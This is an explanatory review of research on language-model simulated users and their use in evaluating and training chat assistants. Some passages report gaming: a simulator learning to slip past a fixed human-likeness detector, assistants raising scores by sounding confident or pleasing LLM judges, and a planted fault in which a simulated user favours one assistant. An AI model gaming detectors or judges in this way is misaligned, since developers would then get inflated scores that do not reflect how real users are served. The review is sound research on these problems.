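Giving a simulator a persona can make it less like real users. When Liu, Yun and colleagues gave simulators a persona tailored to each task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, the simulators talked about themselves far too much. The researchers labeled mentions of things like jobs, health, family and plans, and measured what share of the labels would have to change to match real users. This share was 58.0% for GPT-5.2 playing an unspecified human, 91.5% for GPT-5.2 with a tailored persona, and 22.7% for UserLM, a fine-tuned simulator with no persona.

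### How fine-tuning reverses the training target

An assistant model learns from conversations by predicting the assistant's next message. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, used the same kind of data to build UserLM but had the model predict the user's messages instead. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, then asks for a vegetarian version, and then leaves. This gives three training examples:

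1. Given a one-line summary of the person's aim, write the first message.
2. Given the aim, the first message and the chatbot's reply, write the second message.
3. Given the aim and the whole conversation, produce a marker that ends it.

Training adjusts the model to maximize

Σ log P(uₜ | aim, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where uₜ is the user's message at turn t and aₜ is the chatbot's reply. GPT-4o wrote the aims, and the researchers kept them vague on purpose. A model that receives every detail can simply copy it out, while a model that receives no aim can't be steered toward a particular task.

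To test the result, Naous and colleagues measured perplexity on real users' messages:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word piece))

N is the number of word pieces, and a lower value means that the model predicts people's messages better. On conversations from a separate collection, the larger version, UserLM-8B, had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best existing model in the comparison. A perplexity of 7.4 is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely options for the next word piece. UserLM-8B's opening messages were also about as varied as people's (94.6% against 94.0% on a measure based on vocabulary overlap, where higher means more varied), while GPT-4o's were much more alike (74.4%). Fine-tuning worked better on a raw language model than on one that had already been trained as an assistant, which suggests that assistant training makes it harder for a model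 to learn to imitate users.

A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% on coding and math conversations when a prompted GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. The score may have been lower because UserLM-8B phrased its requests indirectly, as people do, or because it left out things that a person would eventually have mentioned.

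Some evidence supports the second explanation. In tests by Gul and colleagues, UserLM-8B conveyed 88% of the task when it contained one piece of information but only 47% when it contained seven. Real users conveyed 99% even with seven.

### Sounding natural and finishing the task

Gul and colleagues designed UserLM-2.0 to fix this. They started with a fine-tuned model, had it talk to an assistant, and rewarded it after each conversation:

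reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task that the simulated user conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the messages as a real person's and 0 otherwise. The ending term adds 0.2 if the simulated user stops once it has said everything and subtracts 0.2 if it stops too early.

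The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps, because a simulator can learn to evade a fixed one. When they tried a fixed detector, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that got past it, and only 11.3% of its conversations passed the final test of naturalness. Using a language model to judge naturalness worked almost as badly.

| Simulator | Share of task conveyed | Conversations that pass as human | Valid conversations |
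|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (prompted) | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (prompted) | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before the rewards | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

A conversation is valid if it passes as human, conveys at least 80% of the task, meets the quality standard and ends properly. Prompted simulators mostly fail on naturalness, and earlier fine-tuned ones often fail on coverage. UserLM-2.0 does better on both, but the naturalness test is lenient, since a conversation passes if any one of three detectors classifies it as human. Training with rewards made UserLM-2.0's conversations more complete, but also easier to identify for a detector trained to recognize them. That detector gave them an average 9.4% chance of being human, down from 25.3% in the equivalent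 test before that training.

If a developer discarded the invalid conversations, the test would consist mostly of simple tasks, because UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 91% of the time for tasks with one piece of information and 13% of the time for tasks with seven. Gul and colleagues also trained and tested it only on chatbot conversations with one small assistant. They measured how closely it resembles people, but not whether assistants succeed with it as often as they do with people.

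### Why prompted simulators overdo a persona

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, compared simulators with the people they were supposed to imitate. A model read real chatbot conversations and described each user's traits, such as how well they understood this kind of system. Prompted simulators then played users with those traits. An LLM judge rated how well the simulated users and the real people matched the descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated users scored 0.90 and the real people 0.72. The gap was larger with a second judge from another developer (0.86 against 0.58).

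People don't show every trait in every message. An impatient person may wait calmly through one slow reply and snap at the next. A model prompted with a description of a user follows that description throughout, so its behavior becomes more uniform as well as more extreme. When the prompt described how the whole conversation had gone, simulated users wrote highly detailed requests 41.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people, and their conversations were twice as long.

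Profiles taken from complete conversations have another problem, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call look-ahead bias. The profile can reveal how the conversation ended, and the ending depended partly on the assistant. In their example, an old shopping assistant recommends two products equally often. People buy the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so half of them buy something. Suppose half the simulated users are labeled "buys" and half "leaves" to match these records, and they act accordingly. A new assistant that always recommends the first product would sell to 80% of people but only 50% of simulated users, so the test would miss the 30-point improvement.

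Traits work better when they describe the user before the conversation starts, such as low patience, rather than a result, such as "ends up frustrated". Tennenholtz and colleagues also trained simulators to update the user's state at each turn, using only what had happened so far, and gave them a description of the assistant. They tested these simulators on shopping assistants not seen in training. With an unusually terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per message and were negative 11.9% of the time. A simulator trained on whole-conversation profiles wrote 25.4 words and was negative 26.8% of the time, while one with both changes came close to people, at 11.8 words and 12.2%.

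### What the User-Sim Index measures

The User-Sim Index, which Zhou and colleagues created for their τ-bench study, combines resemblance and outcomes in one number from 0 to 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + error reaction + calibration + ratings) / 6

The first four are the behavior scores described earlier. Calibration is 100 minus the calibration error in points, and ratings measures how closely a model's survey answers match those of the participants. The best of the 31 simulators was DeepSeek-V3.1, with

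(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

Batches of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Zhou and colleagues retested five of the simulators with a different assistant and found a similar ranking, though they still compared them with the human conversations with the original assistant.

A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its score on the index, so a developer can't just choose the newest model. Zhou and colleagues compared index scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, and found a clear link only among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Naous and colleagues found that better assistants were worse at simulating users, but Kantharuban and Mueller found that stronger models were sometimes better at it.

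The index is also a poor guide to how accurate a simulator's success rates are, because only one of its six parts measures that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error but an index of 60.3, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 with an error about twice as large. Across the 31 simulators, the rank correlation between the average of the four behavior scores and calibration is 0.13, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.47. Noise in the calibration errors could hide a modest relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

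### Why UserLM does well on chat logs and badly on τ-bench

UserLM-8B had an index of only 62.0, although Liu, Yun and colleagues found that UserLM was closer to real chatbot users than prompted simulators were on most measures. For example, it gave the chatbot praise, complaints and other feedback in nearly the same proportions as people did. Only 6.7% of its feedback labels would have to change to match the human proportions, compared with at least 25% for every prompted simulator.

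These results are compatible because the two tests give the simulator different instructions. In the chat-log test, it receives a one-line aim, similar to the summaries UserLM was trained on. On τ-bench, it receives a detailed script with names, order numbers and conditions, which were deliberately left out of UserLM's training aims. UserLM-8B recited the script, using 4.8 ID-like strings per message compared with 2.6 for people. Its information score was one of the lowest, but its reactions to errors were the third most human-like of the 31 simulators.

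The chat-log test also favored UserLM, partly because some of the logs came from its training collection. In addition, Liu, Yun and colleagues followed its developers' advice to regenerate any message outside a range of 3 to 25 words, so some of its human-like brevity came from this rule rather than from what the model had learned.

### Resemblance and outcomes in the same test

Kantharuban and Mueller provide the most direct evidence on whether simulators that resemble humans more closely give more accurate results. They compared simulators, including several designed to be more human-like, with 483 human conversations on τ-bench, and measured both resemblance and outcomes.

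One of the simulators was their own method, CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings). It compresses a user's conversation into 1,024 numbers, then turns these into up to 15 written instructions about behavior and style. The prompt also includes eight examples from similar users. To create the training data, a model compared real users' messages with those of four ordinary simulators and with other people's conversations, so that the instructions would capture how people differ from simulators and from each other. CUE can imitate a particular participant or generate a new user. Its training didn't use benchmark results.

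An LLM judge measured resemblance by reading pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and guessing which was real. The "detectability" column below shows how far its choices were from an even split, so 0 means it couldn't tell them apart and 50 means it always could. The PPol method repeatedly rewrites a persona-generating program to make simulated users harder to distinguish from people.

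Another model labeled each failed conversation by whether the assistant, the user or the test environment was mainly responsible. A researcher reviewed three batches of 100 labels while refining the categories and changed only one label in the last batch. The final column leaves out failures caused by the user or the environment.

| Simulator | Detectability | Success | Failures caused by the user | Success without user or environment failures |
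|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 61% | 21% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no persona | 44 | 70% | 29% | 81% |
| – with PPol | 9 | 39% | 53% | 66% |
| – with RealUserSim | 24 | 50% | 65% | 74% |
| – with CUE | 18 | 70% | 31% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, no persona | 38 | 40% | 9% | 84% |
| – with PPol | 17 | 27% | 88% | 72% |
| – with RealUserSim | 32 | 29% | 83% | 74% |
| – with CUE | 14 | 73% | 16% | 85% |
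| Llama 3.1 8B, no persona | 44 | 40% | 35% | 53% |
| – with PPol | 18 | 16% | 44% | 30% |
| – with RealUserSim | 30 | 18% | 50% | 36% |
| – with CUE | 22 | 26% | 34% | 43% |

Adding a persona made the simulated user harder to tell from a person in all nine combinations of model and persona method. But it moved the success rate further from people's 61% in seven of the nine, left the gap unchanged in one, and narrowed it only for CUE with Gemini. PPol with GPT-5.4 Mini was the hardest to tell from a person, but its success rate was off by 22 points, compared with 9 points without a persona.

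The main reason is that many of the simulated users made mistakes that caused the assistant to fail. One ended the conversation in the same message that approved the last change, so the assistant couldn't make that change. Another stopped acting as a customer and told the assistant to act as a computer terminal. With RealUserSim, the user caused 65% of failures on GPT-5.4 Mini and 83% on Gemini, compared with 21% with human users. With UserLM-8B, the assistant succeeded only 22% of the time, and the simulated user caused 75% of the failures.

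Human-like simulators do better in the last column. RealUserSim comes within a point of the 75% for people on both GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini, while the same models without a persona are 6 and 9 points too high. UserLM-8B is also fairly close, at 70%. Realistic simulated users may therefore challenge the assistant about as much as people do, provided that they stay on task. This conclusion is tentative because each simulator's excluded failures come from different tasks, so the remaining conversations aren't directly comparable.

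CUE's best result was with Gemini, where it raised the success rate from 40% to 73%, closer to the 61% for people. But with user and environment failures excluded, the rate hardly changed (84% to 85%) and was still about 10 points above people's rate on the same measure. So CUE mostly prevented breakdowns in the test environment, and its simulated users were still too easy for the assistant.

Labels of who caused a failure should be read with some caution. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62% of the failed human conversations they read, three times the share here. They used a different assistant and their participants' conversations went through less screening, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap also suggests that the labels depend on who assigns them.

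### Do simulated users fail in the same cases as people?

A simulator could match people's overall success rate while failing on different tasks, so Kantharuban and Mueller also paired each human conversation with a simulation of the same person doing the same task. They measured how well the simulation's success or failure predicted the person's using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes. Random guessing at the right overall success rate would score about 0.50. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.56 without a persona and 0.57 with CUE, and Gemini scored 0.56 and 0.62. Imitating the particular participant therefore improved the predictions only a little, even though CUE used that person's completed conversation, which could have contained clues to the result despite efforts to remove them.

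CUE was somewhat better at reproducing the kinds of mistakes the assistant made with human users, such as getting stuck on identity checks or passing the customer to a human unnecessarily. With new users generated by CUE on GPT-5.4 Mini, 18% of the assistant's failures would have to change type to match the mix seen with human users, compared with 24% without a persona, though the margins of error overlap. Kantharuban and Mueller tested only one assistant on these tasks, so they can't say whether any of the simulators would rank assistants more accurately.

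### When resemblance helps

Human-like behavior can improve accuracy when it affects how hard the assistant's job is. In the search study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, the wording of a query determined what the system found, and in the 2024 test only the fine-tuned simulator had no detectable bias. On τ-bench, the simulated user also has to remember a script and approve each step, so more natural writing can't make up for losing track of the task. Even a simulator that stays on task may copy the wrong habits. The human-habits prompt that made GPT-5 mini's success rates less accurate also lowered its User-Sim Index from 70.9 to 64.6.

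It also helps if the training data show what people do with the assistant's answers. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) asked people to solve 396 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, by talking to one of two assistants. Across 7,336 conversations, an assistant's accuracy alone didn't predict how accurate people were when they used it. The researchers then fine-tuned a simulator on some of the data. According to Liu, Yun and colleagues, the simulator learned to write the first question and the follow-ups and to decide when to stop and answer. It could therefore learn when people accept a wrong answer or ignore a right one. A simulator trained only on users' messages to a chatbot would have no direct evidence of this.

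On questions left out of the training, fine-tuning raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy by more than 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is better evidence than lower perplexity or a fooled detector, because it tests the simulator on the result it is supposed to predict. But a correlation doesn't show that simulated accuracy was at the same level as human accuracy, and the gain required human conversations from the same kind of task. Developers may still want human-like simulators for training assistants, since people have preferred assistants trained with fine-tuned ones. Without any human results, though, a developer can't tell whether a more realistic simulator brings evaluation scores closer to those from people or moves them further away.

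## Do assistants trained with simulated users serve real people better?

Assistants trained with simulated users sometimes serve people better, depending on the simulator and on what the training rewards. In an experiment that varied only the simulator, people preferred an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator to the untrained version, but saw no benefit from training with a prompted one. In two other studies, training with a prompted simulator did help people, possibly because the reward depended on more than the approval of a simulated user or a judge.

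### Why training exposes a simulator's flaws

A test with simulated users scores an assistant as it is. Training changes the assistant thousands of times in whatever direction raises the score. As before, an assistant's simulated score S is its score with people, H, plus the simulator's error, e, so the gain from training is

S(after) − S(before) = [H(after) − H(before)] + [e(after) − e(before)]

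Training can raise the simulated score by improving H, the result with real people, or by increasing e, the simulator's error. If a simulated user politely accepts wrong answers, an assistant may gain more by sounding confident than by being right, so e rises while H stays the same or falls. A simulator that overrates all existing assistants equally could therefore still overrate an assistant trained with it by more.

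Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, found that prompted simulators accepted incorrect output and gave away correct answers too early. They also proved a limit on how far an assistant's total reward with simulated users can be from its total with people:

gap ≤ R × Σ (T − i) × δᵢ, for turns i = 0 to T − 1

Here T is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward per turn, and δᵢ is how much the simulator's reaction at turn i differs from a person's. Early errors count most because they affect every later turn. If δ is the same at each turn, the limit is 15Rδ for five turns and 55Rδ for ten. This is a worst case, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

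### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulators. Each training run repeated the same loop:

1. The simulator receives a short summary of what a real person wanted from a chatbot. The assistant doesn't see it.
2. The simulator and the assistant talk for up to five exchanges.
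3. Two LLM judges, which can see the summary, score the conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness.
4. The assistant gets five attempts at each task. Training makes its replies in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. The basic prompted simulator had instructions to be vague, avoid effort and sometimes make mistakes. A second version started with a real person's first message and made up the rest, and a third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on real users' messages and also started with a real first message.

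The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. In each of at least five turns, they chose the better of two replies, and the conversation continued from it. Ties counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
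| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, against basic prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the fine-tuned simulator had a clear but modest benefit, since people still preferred the untrained assistant's reply about 40% of the time. They often described the trained assistant's writing as personal and natural, but some found it too long.

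The intervals account for chance in who took part and what they chose, but not in training, because people tried only one assistant trained with each simulator. That could matter, because Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained an assistant three times with the same settings and got success rates up to 6.1 points apart on booking tasks. The two simulators in the human study also differed in more than fine-tuning, because only the fine-tuned one started with real first messages.

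### First messages, personas and simulator size

Suh and colleagues separated these effects with WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real chatbot conversations. The assistant writes only the final reply, and three LLM judges that weren't used in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Basic prompted | 53.6% |
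| Prompted, with real first messages | 56.6% |
| Prompted, with real first messages and personas | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% |

Real first messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the basic prompted simulator and the fine-tuned one. Personas added 1.1 points, about one standard error. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them only 51.0% of the time (±2.8), so it isn't clear that personas helped.

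Using a larger and newer model as the prompted simulator didn't clearly help either (59.2% with Qwen3-32B). A larger fine-tuned simulator raised the score to 64.8%, but the gain came when the simulator grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters. Going from 7 to 14 billion made almost no difference.

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic prompted one was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on these tasks depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, and talking to a better simulated user doesn't teach it to do that. Their human study covered only writing, so people would probably notice less improvement in an assistant used for code.

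Much of the gain may not require a simulator. Suh and colleagues also trained a copy of the assistant on real conversations, grading its reply to each message without simulating what came next. It met 61.0% of the requirements, almost the same as the copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench also tests single replies to real conversations, which favors this method, and no people tried this assistant. Still, the result suggests that real users' messages matter more than the simulated conversation that follows.

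### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

In a cross-simulator test, an assistant trained with one simulator talks to other simulators. Suh and colleagues ran this test with the same two judges as in training, and the table shows the judges' scores out of 100. The later fine-tuned simulator was trained on newer conversations with different chatbots.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic prompted | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
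|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Later fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When the basic prompted simulator plays the user, the assistant trained with it looks as good as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When the fine-tuned simulator plays the user, the first assistant is 9.6 points behind. People also preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, so testing the assistants with both simulators gave a useful warning. Short conversations could miss such a problem. Suh and colleagues also compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained on real first messages and prompted replies. The gap between them grew with conversation length, but only when the fine-tuned simulator played the user.

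Training with the basic prompted simulator raised the assistant's score by 20.0 points with that simulator and by 12.0 with the fine-tuned one, but people saw no improvement. Switching simulators therefore revealed only part of the problem. One likely reason is that the assistant had learned to give responses that the two judges score highly, which would raise its score with any simulated user. On WildBench, which uses different judges, it beat the untrained assistant only 55.4% of the time, which is closer to the human result. Developers should therefore test with different judges as well as a different simulator.

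People have compared only two of the trained assistants, so there is little evidence that this test predicts human preferences. The test is most useful for ruling out assistants before paying for a human study (Suh and colleagues paid participants about $2,830 in total). If most of an assistant's gain disappears with other simulators, the assistant probably isn't ready for a human study. If the gain remains, people may still not notice it, because the simulators can share errors.

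### When prompted simulators did help people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a prompted GPT-4o mini as the user. For each possible reply, they simulated the next few turns and scored where the conversation led. In the document-writing tasks, the simulator had a real article as its goal, and the reward was

reward = similarity to the article − penalty for length + judge's score for interactivity

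Each of 201 people then wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight exchanges. Of those who used the assistant trained with simulated users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained one. They also finished 10.4% faster than people using the untrained assistant, and 15.6% faster than people using an untrained assistant instructed to ask questions.

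The paper's headline figure of 17.6% higher satisfaction seems to be a gap in percentage points, since it equals the difference between 56.9% and 39.3%. The percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which would give that gap a margin of error of about ±18 points. The difference in how many people found the assistant highly engaging (63.8% against 42.6%) is somewhat stronger evidence.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports another success, with an assistant that asks questions before writing a description for an image generator. In training, the simulated user had the full description of a photo but revealed only what the assistant asked about, and the reward was the share of hidden details that ended up in the final description. In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate photos, for 456 rounds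 in total. With the trained assistant, they answered fewer questions (2.8 per round instead of 4.9) and finished sooner. The questions also moved the image about twice as far toward the photo, on an automatic measure of similarity.

The reward is a more likely explanation than the prompt's wording for why these assistants helped people and Suh and colleagues' didn't. Suh and colleagues rewarded only the judges' opinion of helpfulness, while the other two studies compared the result with a specific article or list of details, which an assistant can't match just by pleasing an agreeable user. Pranav M R and colleagues' simulated user also had a much easier job, since it only had to answer factual questions. The prompt's wording probably doesn't explain the difference, because Suh and colleagues adapted their prompt from *CollabLLM*.

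The human studies differed too. Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn, which could mean comparing a good question with a finished draft. Wu and colleagues' participants rated the document at the end, after the assistant's questions had had time to improve it. The assistants and training methods also differed, so no single explanation is established. A separate standard is also not always necessary. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants did better on WildBench when the reward came from the simulator than when it came from a separate judge.

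### Training with less cooperative users

If real users are vague or impatient, training with vague or impatient simulators seems an obvious remedy, but making users harder has not reliably helped. Bao and colleagues replaced random sentences in the simulated user's messages with "[inaudible]". The user didn't know that anything was missing. They trained assistants with and without this masking, then tested them with about 40% of sentences masked:

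| Qwen3.5-4B assistant | τ²-bench retail | ToolWOZ (bookings) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with clear users | 41.2% | 74.6% |
| Trained with 40% masking | 39.2% | 74.8% |

Practice with masked messages made no real difference. Telling the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a masked message, but hardly changed its success. Bao and colleagues found that the assistant was bad at recognizing what was missing. They then had it write down what the task required, what it still lacked and how it was getting the missing information, and used these notes to compare individual turns across attempts. With this method, a smaller assistant succeeded with masked users on ToolWOZ 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% after ordinary training on masked messages.

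These results may not carry over to people, because all of the tests used simulated users and random masking resembles a bad phone line more than a customer who forgets something. Pranav M R and colleagues found a similar result with impatience. When tested on simulated users who might stop answering, an assistant trained with such users recovered 65.9% of hidden details, while one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

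*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a simulator trained on human conversations, people's own accounts of what they were thinking, and 13 difficult behaviors. These include hiding what they want, gradually changing the requirements and refusing to clarify. Across eight kinds of task, assistants trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The assistants trained with the new simulator also did better with all nine simulators in the test, none of which had been used in training. But the new simulator differs from GPT-5.5 in many ways, so this doesn't show that the difficult behaviors caused the improvement.

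Phan and colleagues' comparison with people tests the simulators, not the assistants trained with them. On τ-bench, they report that a GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial models as the user. Purpose-built simulators came within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with the older GPT-5.2 as the assistant. If the human figure comes from those conversations, part of the gap reflects a better assistant rather than easier users.

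### What a training result says about evaluation

A simulator can be useful for training without being realistic or giving accurate scores. Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant with simulated users that answered every question, whereas real people stopped after a median of three. The training still worked, because it only had to teach the assistant to ask better questions.

Training with the fine-tuned simulator in Suh and colleagues' experiment produced the assistant that people preferred, but the simulator didn't test assistants accurately. When it played the user in tests, training with the basic prompted simulator seemed to improve the assistant by 12.0 points, and training with the fine-tuned one instead added another 9.6. People noticed only the second, smaller gain. The human study covered a narrower range of tasks, which may explain part of the mismatch.

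Conversely, a simulator that works poorly for training assistants could still rank those that were never trained with it, because they haven't learned to exploit its flaws. But researchers shouldn't use it to measure the progress of an assistant trained with it. Suh and colleagues point out that earlier studies of simulator-trained assistants did this, using the same prompted simulator for training and evaluation.

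## How can a simulated user be tested, and corrected with a small human study?

Developers can test a simulated user by comparing it with real users, and they can test the comparison by planting faults it should catch. A small human study can correct a simulated score. But with today's simulators, the corrected score is rarely much more precise than the human result alone, and the correction may not work for the next assistant.

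### Ten deliberate faults

A high score for realism means little if a bad simulator would have scored just as high. Researchers at UCLA and the evaluation company Arena checked for this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, published in November 2026. They started with real sessions in which people used an assistant to work on apps, games, designs and similar projects. A language model wrote a profile of each user, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a newly assigned assistant. To see whether the scores changed, they repeated each session with the same assistant and one fault built into the simulated user. Meshi and colleagues had instead made the assistant worse, to see whether simulated users would react.

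| Fault | What the simulated user does | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Favoritism | Excuses one assistant's errors and praises its work | Comparison of assistants |
| Inherited grudge | Stays dissatisfied because the real user disliked an earlier assistant | Comparison of assistants |
| Approving broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts | Typical behavior |
| Stopping early | Sends about half as many messages as the real user | Typical behavior |
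| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | Typical behavior |
| Changed goal | Wants something decisively different, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition | Match with the individual |
| Forgotten requirements | Loses the list of requirements, apart from those in the opening message | Match with the individual |
| Changed style | Writes formally instead of casually, for example | Match with the individual |
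| Changed language | Switches to Chinese, or to English if the real user wrote in another language | Match with the individual |
| Debugging | Diagnoses problems and proposes fixes for the assistant | Match with the individual |

The researchers took some of these faults from earlier studies and others from their own analysis of 442,516 real sessions and 20,100 simulated ones. They then tried three existing sets of measures:

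- SimulatorArena's measures compare the simulated user's writing and interaction style with the real user's, collect ratings of the assistant, and include a test of whether the user seems human.
- The measures from Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, use an LLM judge to check whether the simulated user's messages fit the profile, goal and knowledge in its prompt.
- SWE-Together's measures check how many of the real user's requests the simulated user made and whether it added others. They also count corrections and signs of frustration.

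A set of measures caught a fault if at least one of them gave the faulty version a reliably lower score. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults, and VISTA caught five. SimulatorArena's misses included changed goals, SWE-Together's included a switch to another language, and VISTA's included forgotten requirements. The combined scores were actually higher when the simulated user wrongly approved broken work. All three VISTA scores rose for this fault, perhaps because a user who agrees to everything rarely contradicts a profile.

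VISTA's result covers only its checks of realism. VISTA also measures how varied the assistant's use of tools is and how many different failures the simulated user uncovers, but the researchers didn't test those measures.

None of the three detected favoritism, the fault that most directly threatens a benchmark. A simulated user can pursue the right goal in the right style and still favor one assistant, so the problem may show up only when researchers compare assistants. SimulatorArena came close to detecting it. Favoritism lowered its ranking agreement by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the margin of error included zero.

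### A suite with three levels

The researchers then designed their own suite, which caught all ten faults. It scores a simulator from 0 to 100 on each of three levels:

1. For ranking agreement, an LLM judge labels the user's reactions to each assistant. The assistant's score is (acceptances + endings − corrections − rejections) / all labeled reactions. The suite ranks the assistants by this score and compares the order with a reference ranking.
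2. For typical behavior, it compares groups of simulated and real users on what they do (such as reporting a bug or adding a task), how much they write, how they react to errors, and how much of the information comes from them.
3. For the match with the individual, LLM judges check whether the simulated user kept the real user's goal, requirements, style and standards.

The new suite's score of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers say that gaps in the earlier measures motivated the suite, so they designed it with these faults in mind. A fairer test would use faults that someone else chose afterwards. The scoring rule also favors suites with many measures, because each measure is another chance to catch a fault. The new suite has eight main measures, while VISTA has three.

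The new suite detected some faults only narrowly. Favoritism lowered its ranking agreement by 0.04, barely more than the 0.03 drop in SimulatorArena, but only the new suite's margin of error excluded zero. Stopping early lowered the score for keeping the user's requirements, but the normal version beat the faulty one in only 56% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Two faults, stopping early and approving broken work, made the simulated users look more human on the second level. The normal simulator sent more messages than real users do, so stopping early brought its sessions closer to the human length. Approving broken work should have lowered the score for reactions to errors, which compares simulated and real users on how much more often they respond negatively after an error than at other times. The score instead rose in 88% of random samples, possibly because the normal simulator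 reacted to errors more strongly than people do and the fault weakened that reaction. The suite still caught this fault through the mix of actions.

The measures are also much better at judging a whole simulator than a single conversation. If a developer wanted to filter out 95% of the simulated conversations with a fault that affects how well they match the individual, even the best measure would also discard 90% of the normal ones.

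### Six simulators on 351 real sessions

The researchers used the suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, and used nine assistants for the ranking. Three of the simulators followed the researchers' own design, which gives a model the user's profile. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on the three levels, for example (47 × 87 × 83)^(1/3) = 70.

| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Typical behavior | Match with the individual | Overall |
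|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | **87** | 83 | **70** |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | **57** | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | **84** | 64 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B (fine-tuned) | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led on all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator put 6 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the wrong order, while the Sonnet 5 simulator put 10 in the wrong order even though it behaved more like real users. The two simulators that ranked the assistants least accurately tied for second on typical behavior. Across all six simulators, the rank correlation between ranking accuracy and typical behavior is about zero. Six simulators are too few to rule out a relationship, but a developer who wants to compare assistants can't choose a simulator by its behavior score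 alone.

One pair of conversations shows how a realistic simulated user can produce a poor ranking of assistants. The user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One assistant delivered two image files and the other only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator, but the user told both that the result was perfect.

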